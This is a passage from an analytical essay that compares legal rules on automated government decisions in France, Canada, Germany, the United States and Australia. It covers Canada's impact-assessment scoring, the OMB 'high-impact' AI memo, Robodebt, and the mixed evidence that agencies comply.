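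The Council added that the authority must master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. It concluded that an individual decision cannot rest solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules "without the control and validation" of the authority.

That qualification allows machine learning. An agency could use past cases to develop a new rule, test it, approve it, and leave it unchanged until the next approval. It could not let the program adjust the thresholds itself. Someone can still be blamed because, unlike the lift system in Matthias's office-tower example, the program can't drift away from what officials inspected.

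The explicit ban does not cover a large neural network that no longer learns, because it doesn't revise its rules. But officials may be unable to explain in detail why it refused a particular person, and a strict reading of the duty to master the system would exclude it too. The ruling also concerns only decisions that rest *solely* on an algorithm, so an authority might try to escape it by adding a token human reviewer, as it might with Article 22 of the GDPR.

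### Canada: a score decides

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to most federal departments. Before using a system that makes or supports decisions about people or businesses, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels. In the 2023 version, the levels differ mainly as follows.

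| Level | Typical impact | Who may make the final decision | Expert reviewers | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The machine | None | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The machine | At least one | No special approval |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person | At least one | The department's deputy head |
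| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person | At least two | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At every level, departments must test for bias before launch, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

The government has since amended the directive, and existing systems must comply by 24 June 2026, according to *SCITUS* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments, kept the line between Levels II and III. It proposed that departments record complaints and human overrides and use them to find faults. That would have helped in Robodebt, where each successful appeal settled only one person's debt.

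The level comes from a questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points. They cover the decision's effects on people's rights, health and finances, how long those effects last, whether they are reversible, what data the system uses, and whether the algorithm will learn as it is used. A score of 51% or more puts the system at Level III, and 76% or more at Level IV. Another 41 questions cover precautions, such as audit trails and consultation. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, it may deduct 15% from its risk score.

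A system that scores 90 risk points, or 53%, is at Level III, so a person must make each final decision. If the department has taken enough precautions, the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II, where the machine may decide alone. Giving credit for precautions is reasonable because they can make errors rarer, but they don't necessarily make a wrong decision easier to reverse.

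The weighting also means that high stakes alone don't guarantee a human decision. The questions about impact are worth at most 52 points, so a system with the worst possible effects and no points elsewhere would score only 31% and land at Level II. This is an extreme case, because a system that can ruin someone's life will usually also get points for using personal data. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so knowing less can lower a system's score. But departments have to repeat the assessment before launch, when they should know more.

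Canada's immigration department uses a Level II system to sort applications for visitor visas. Das, Tamura and colleagues studied its published assessment in *Is This Not Enough?* (2026). The system can find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse one. Even when the system finds an applicant eligible, officers still screen that person for other problems, such as security risks. The department also hides the system's rules and analysis from officers, which should reduce automation bias.

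Automating only favourable decisions is a good way to save officers' time without letting a machine refuse anyone. Applicants still face some risk, because the system also sorts the remaining files and may affect how long they wait. The assessment rates the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". But in the online discussions that Das and colleagues analysed, people described how delays and refusals affected their plans for work and family. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her at the birth, but Canada had already refused them visas once, and she was unsure whether to reapply immediately or wait until the following year. Those accounts do not show that the system caused the delays or refusals.

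### A late-filing penalty and a refusal of asylum

Under all three countries' rules, a machine may impose a penalty for a late tax return if the law fixes the penalty by formula, but only a person may refuse an asylum claim, though the reasons differ.

| | Fixed late-filing penalty | Refusal of asylum |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A machine may decide, because the tax code permits it | A person must decide, because no law permits a machine to |
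| France | A machine may decide, if officials can explain the program and the woman can appeal | A person must decide, because the file contains sensitive data |
| Canada | A machine may decide, because the directive does not apply | A person must decide if the system is at Level III or IV, and immigration law requires a hearing |

German tax offices can choose whether to penalise some late returns. But if a return is still missing 14 months after the end of the tax year, they generally must charge a set amount, which a machine can add to an automated assessment.

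The discretion test may not protect the asylum seeker, which is surprising. German officials must grant him refugee status if he meets the legal conditions, and courts fully re-examine whether he does. Deciding whether to believe his story takes a great deal of judgment, but in the technical sense officials have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Section 35a keeps the machine out only because no law lets it in. (Asylum law separately requires a personal interview in most cases.)

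In France, the penalty is a simple calculation that officials can explain. The asylum claim will probably depend on the applicant's religion, ethnicity or political opinions, so an algorithm could not be the sole basis for refusing it, even if the algorithm's rules were fixed and clear.

The Canadian penalty falls outside the directive for two reasons. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute, and that the directive does not cover systems that only automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria. A system that refused asylum should score at least Level III, because deportation is hard to undo. Even if the questionnaire produced a lower level, Canada's immigration law would prevent the refusal of a claim without a hearing, although the refugee board may accept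 some claims without one.

The rules differ more on the tenant's housing benefit. In Germany, a machine could refuse her unless something in her case called for an official. In France, it could not do so alone if her file included a disability. In Canada, if a federal department ran the program, whether a machine could refuse her alone would depend on the score, unless the department concluded that the program only applied straightforward criteria and needed no score.

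### The United States: "high-impact" AI

American federal rules do not reserve any class of decisions for people. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the president, issued a memorandum on their use of AI. According to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), the memorandum tells agencies to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI while managing the risks of "high-impact" uses. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* quotes the definition, which covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot avoid the category by having an employee sign each decision. The CJEU reasoned similarly about credit scores in SCHUFA.

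According to the National Law Review, agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects throughout its use, train staff, provide for human intervention, and offer appeals or other remedies. They must stop or pause any use that does not comply. They can grant waivers, but must publicly report and justify them.

The memorandum kept much of the previous administration's approach. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that the memorandum merged two older categories, AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump rules to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

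The memorandum's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, which is a significant gap. A federal program that worked like Michigan's MiDAS, which treated unanswered questions as evidence of fraud, would probably not count as high-impact AI however many people it accused.

### Australia: a framework still to come

The Robodebt royal commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle (iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). It consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026, it assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for federal agencies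 (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*).

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions, and require risk assessments and explanations. It therefore combines the German approach with part of the Canadian one. The bill is still before parliament, but the government is developing its own safeguards and is therefore unlikely to support it, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

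Meanwhile, the government proposed the opposite for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. Feedbagel's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns* quotes wording from the bill that would explicitly allow automation where a decision involves discretion, an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. Former Human Rights Commissioner Santow and co-author Sacher (2026) objected in June that the bill had few safeguards and should spell out which decisions were safe to automate. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that an NDIS bill passed in August amid denials about automation.

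A separate system for penalising job-seekers shows why discretion matters. Parliament changed the law in 2022 so that officials had to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling their payments for breaking the rules. The software kept cancelling payments automatically, and in 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that 964 people had lost theirs unlawfully. The government suspended some of the most severe penalties, but *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that they were due to resume in late October 2026, after changes to the IT system and staff training. Advocates told Brookes that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

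From 10 December 2026, federal agencies and many businesses will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or help to make. This general duty may help people discover that a program was involved, but it does not prevent automated decisions.

### Which trigger would have caught Robodebt?

Discretion is the easiest trigger to apply early, because a lawyer can read the statute before anyone writes code. On its own, it would probably have missed Robodebt, since fixed rules are meant to determine whether someone has been overpaid. Section 35a's other condition, that a specific law must authorise the automation, might have caught it. The Australian department would have had to describe income averaging to parliament, and its own lawyers had already advised that averaging required a change in the law.

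The French ban on software that changes itself would not have helped, because the averaging formula never changed, but the duty to explain might have. A letter with the sentence "We divided your annual earnings by 26 and assumed you earned that amount every fortnight" would have shown a casual waitress what was wrong.

A trigger based on stakes fits the harm better, because large debts can devastate people on low incomes. Canada's questionnaire would have added points to the scheme's risk score for that, and even Level II would have required an expert review. But a department convinced that averaging was just a calculation under existing law might have decided that the directive did not apply. Any exemption for simple rules has this problem, because the officials who claim the exemption may have misread the law. The American rules would probably not have covered the scheme either, because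 the formula was not AI.

**Reversibility** is the criterion closest to Wiener's reason for scrutiny, that people cannot correct some mistakes in time. Of these rules, only Canada's explicitly counts reversibility, as one factor among many. It is also hard to judge in advance. An official filling in a form in 2015 might have called the Australian debts fully reversible because the government could refund every dollar it had wrongly collected, but refunds could not undo the suicides that followed debt notices.

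No single trigger is sufficient, and each fails in different cases. An outsider can check for discretion and self-modification, but the agency that wants to use the system estimates the stakes itself. The written justification and public approval that Green proposes would reduce that conflict of interest.

### Do agencies follow the rules?

The evidence is patchy and not encouraging. Canada had required impact assessments for about four years when The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted only 18 published ones. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, likewise noted that departments are supposed to publish their assessments and that some are available.

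In November 2025, Canada published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 federal institutions. Comparing 409 with 18 would exaggerate the failure, because many of the registered systems do not make or support decisions about people, and some are only experiments. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% were for internal use, but also that the register has little information about staff training or how much discretion people keep. Readers therefore often cannot tell from it whether an officer can overrule a system.

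*Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) describes research that found many Australian agencies are not properly meeting their duty to report on their use of AI. The Australian government has also scrapped a planned advisory body on AI. American agencies had until April 2026 to document that their high-impact AI complied. But because they classify their own systems and can grant their own waivers, these documents are weak evidence of how the systems work in practice.

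The consequences of breaking the rules also differ. Canada's directive is an internal government policy, and the penalties it mentions are for departments and officials. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision in France has been void if it does not tell the person that an algorithm made it. This gives people a strong reason to challenge such a decision, but without the notice they may not suspect that a machine made it.
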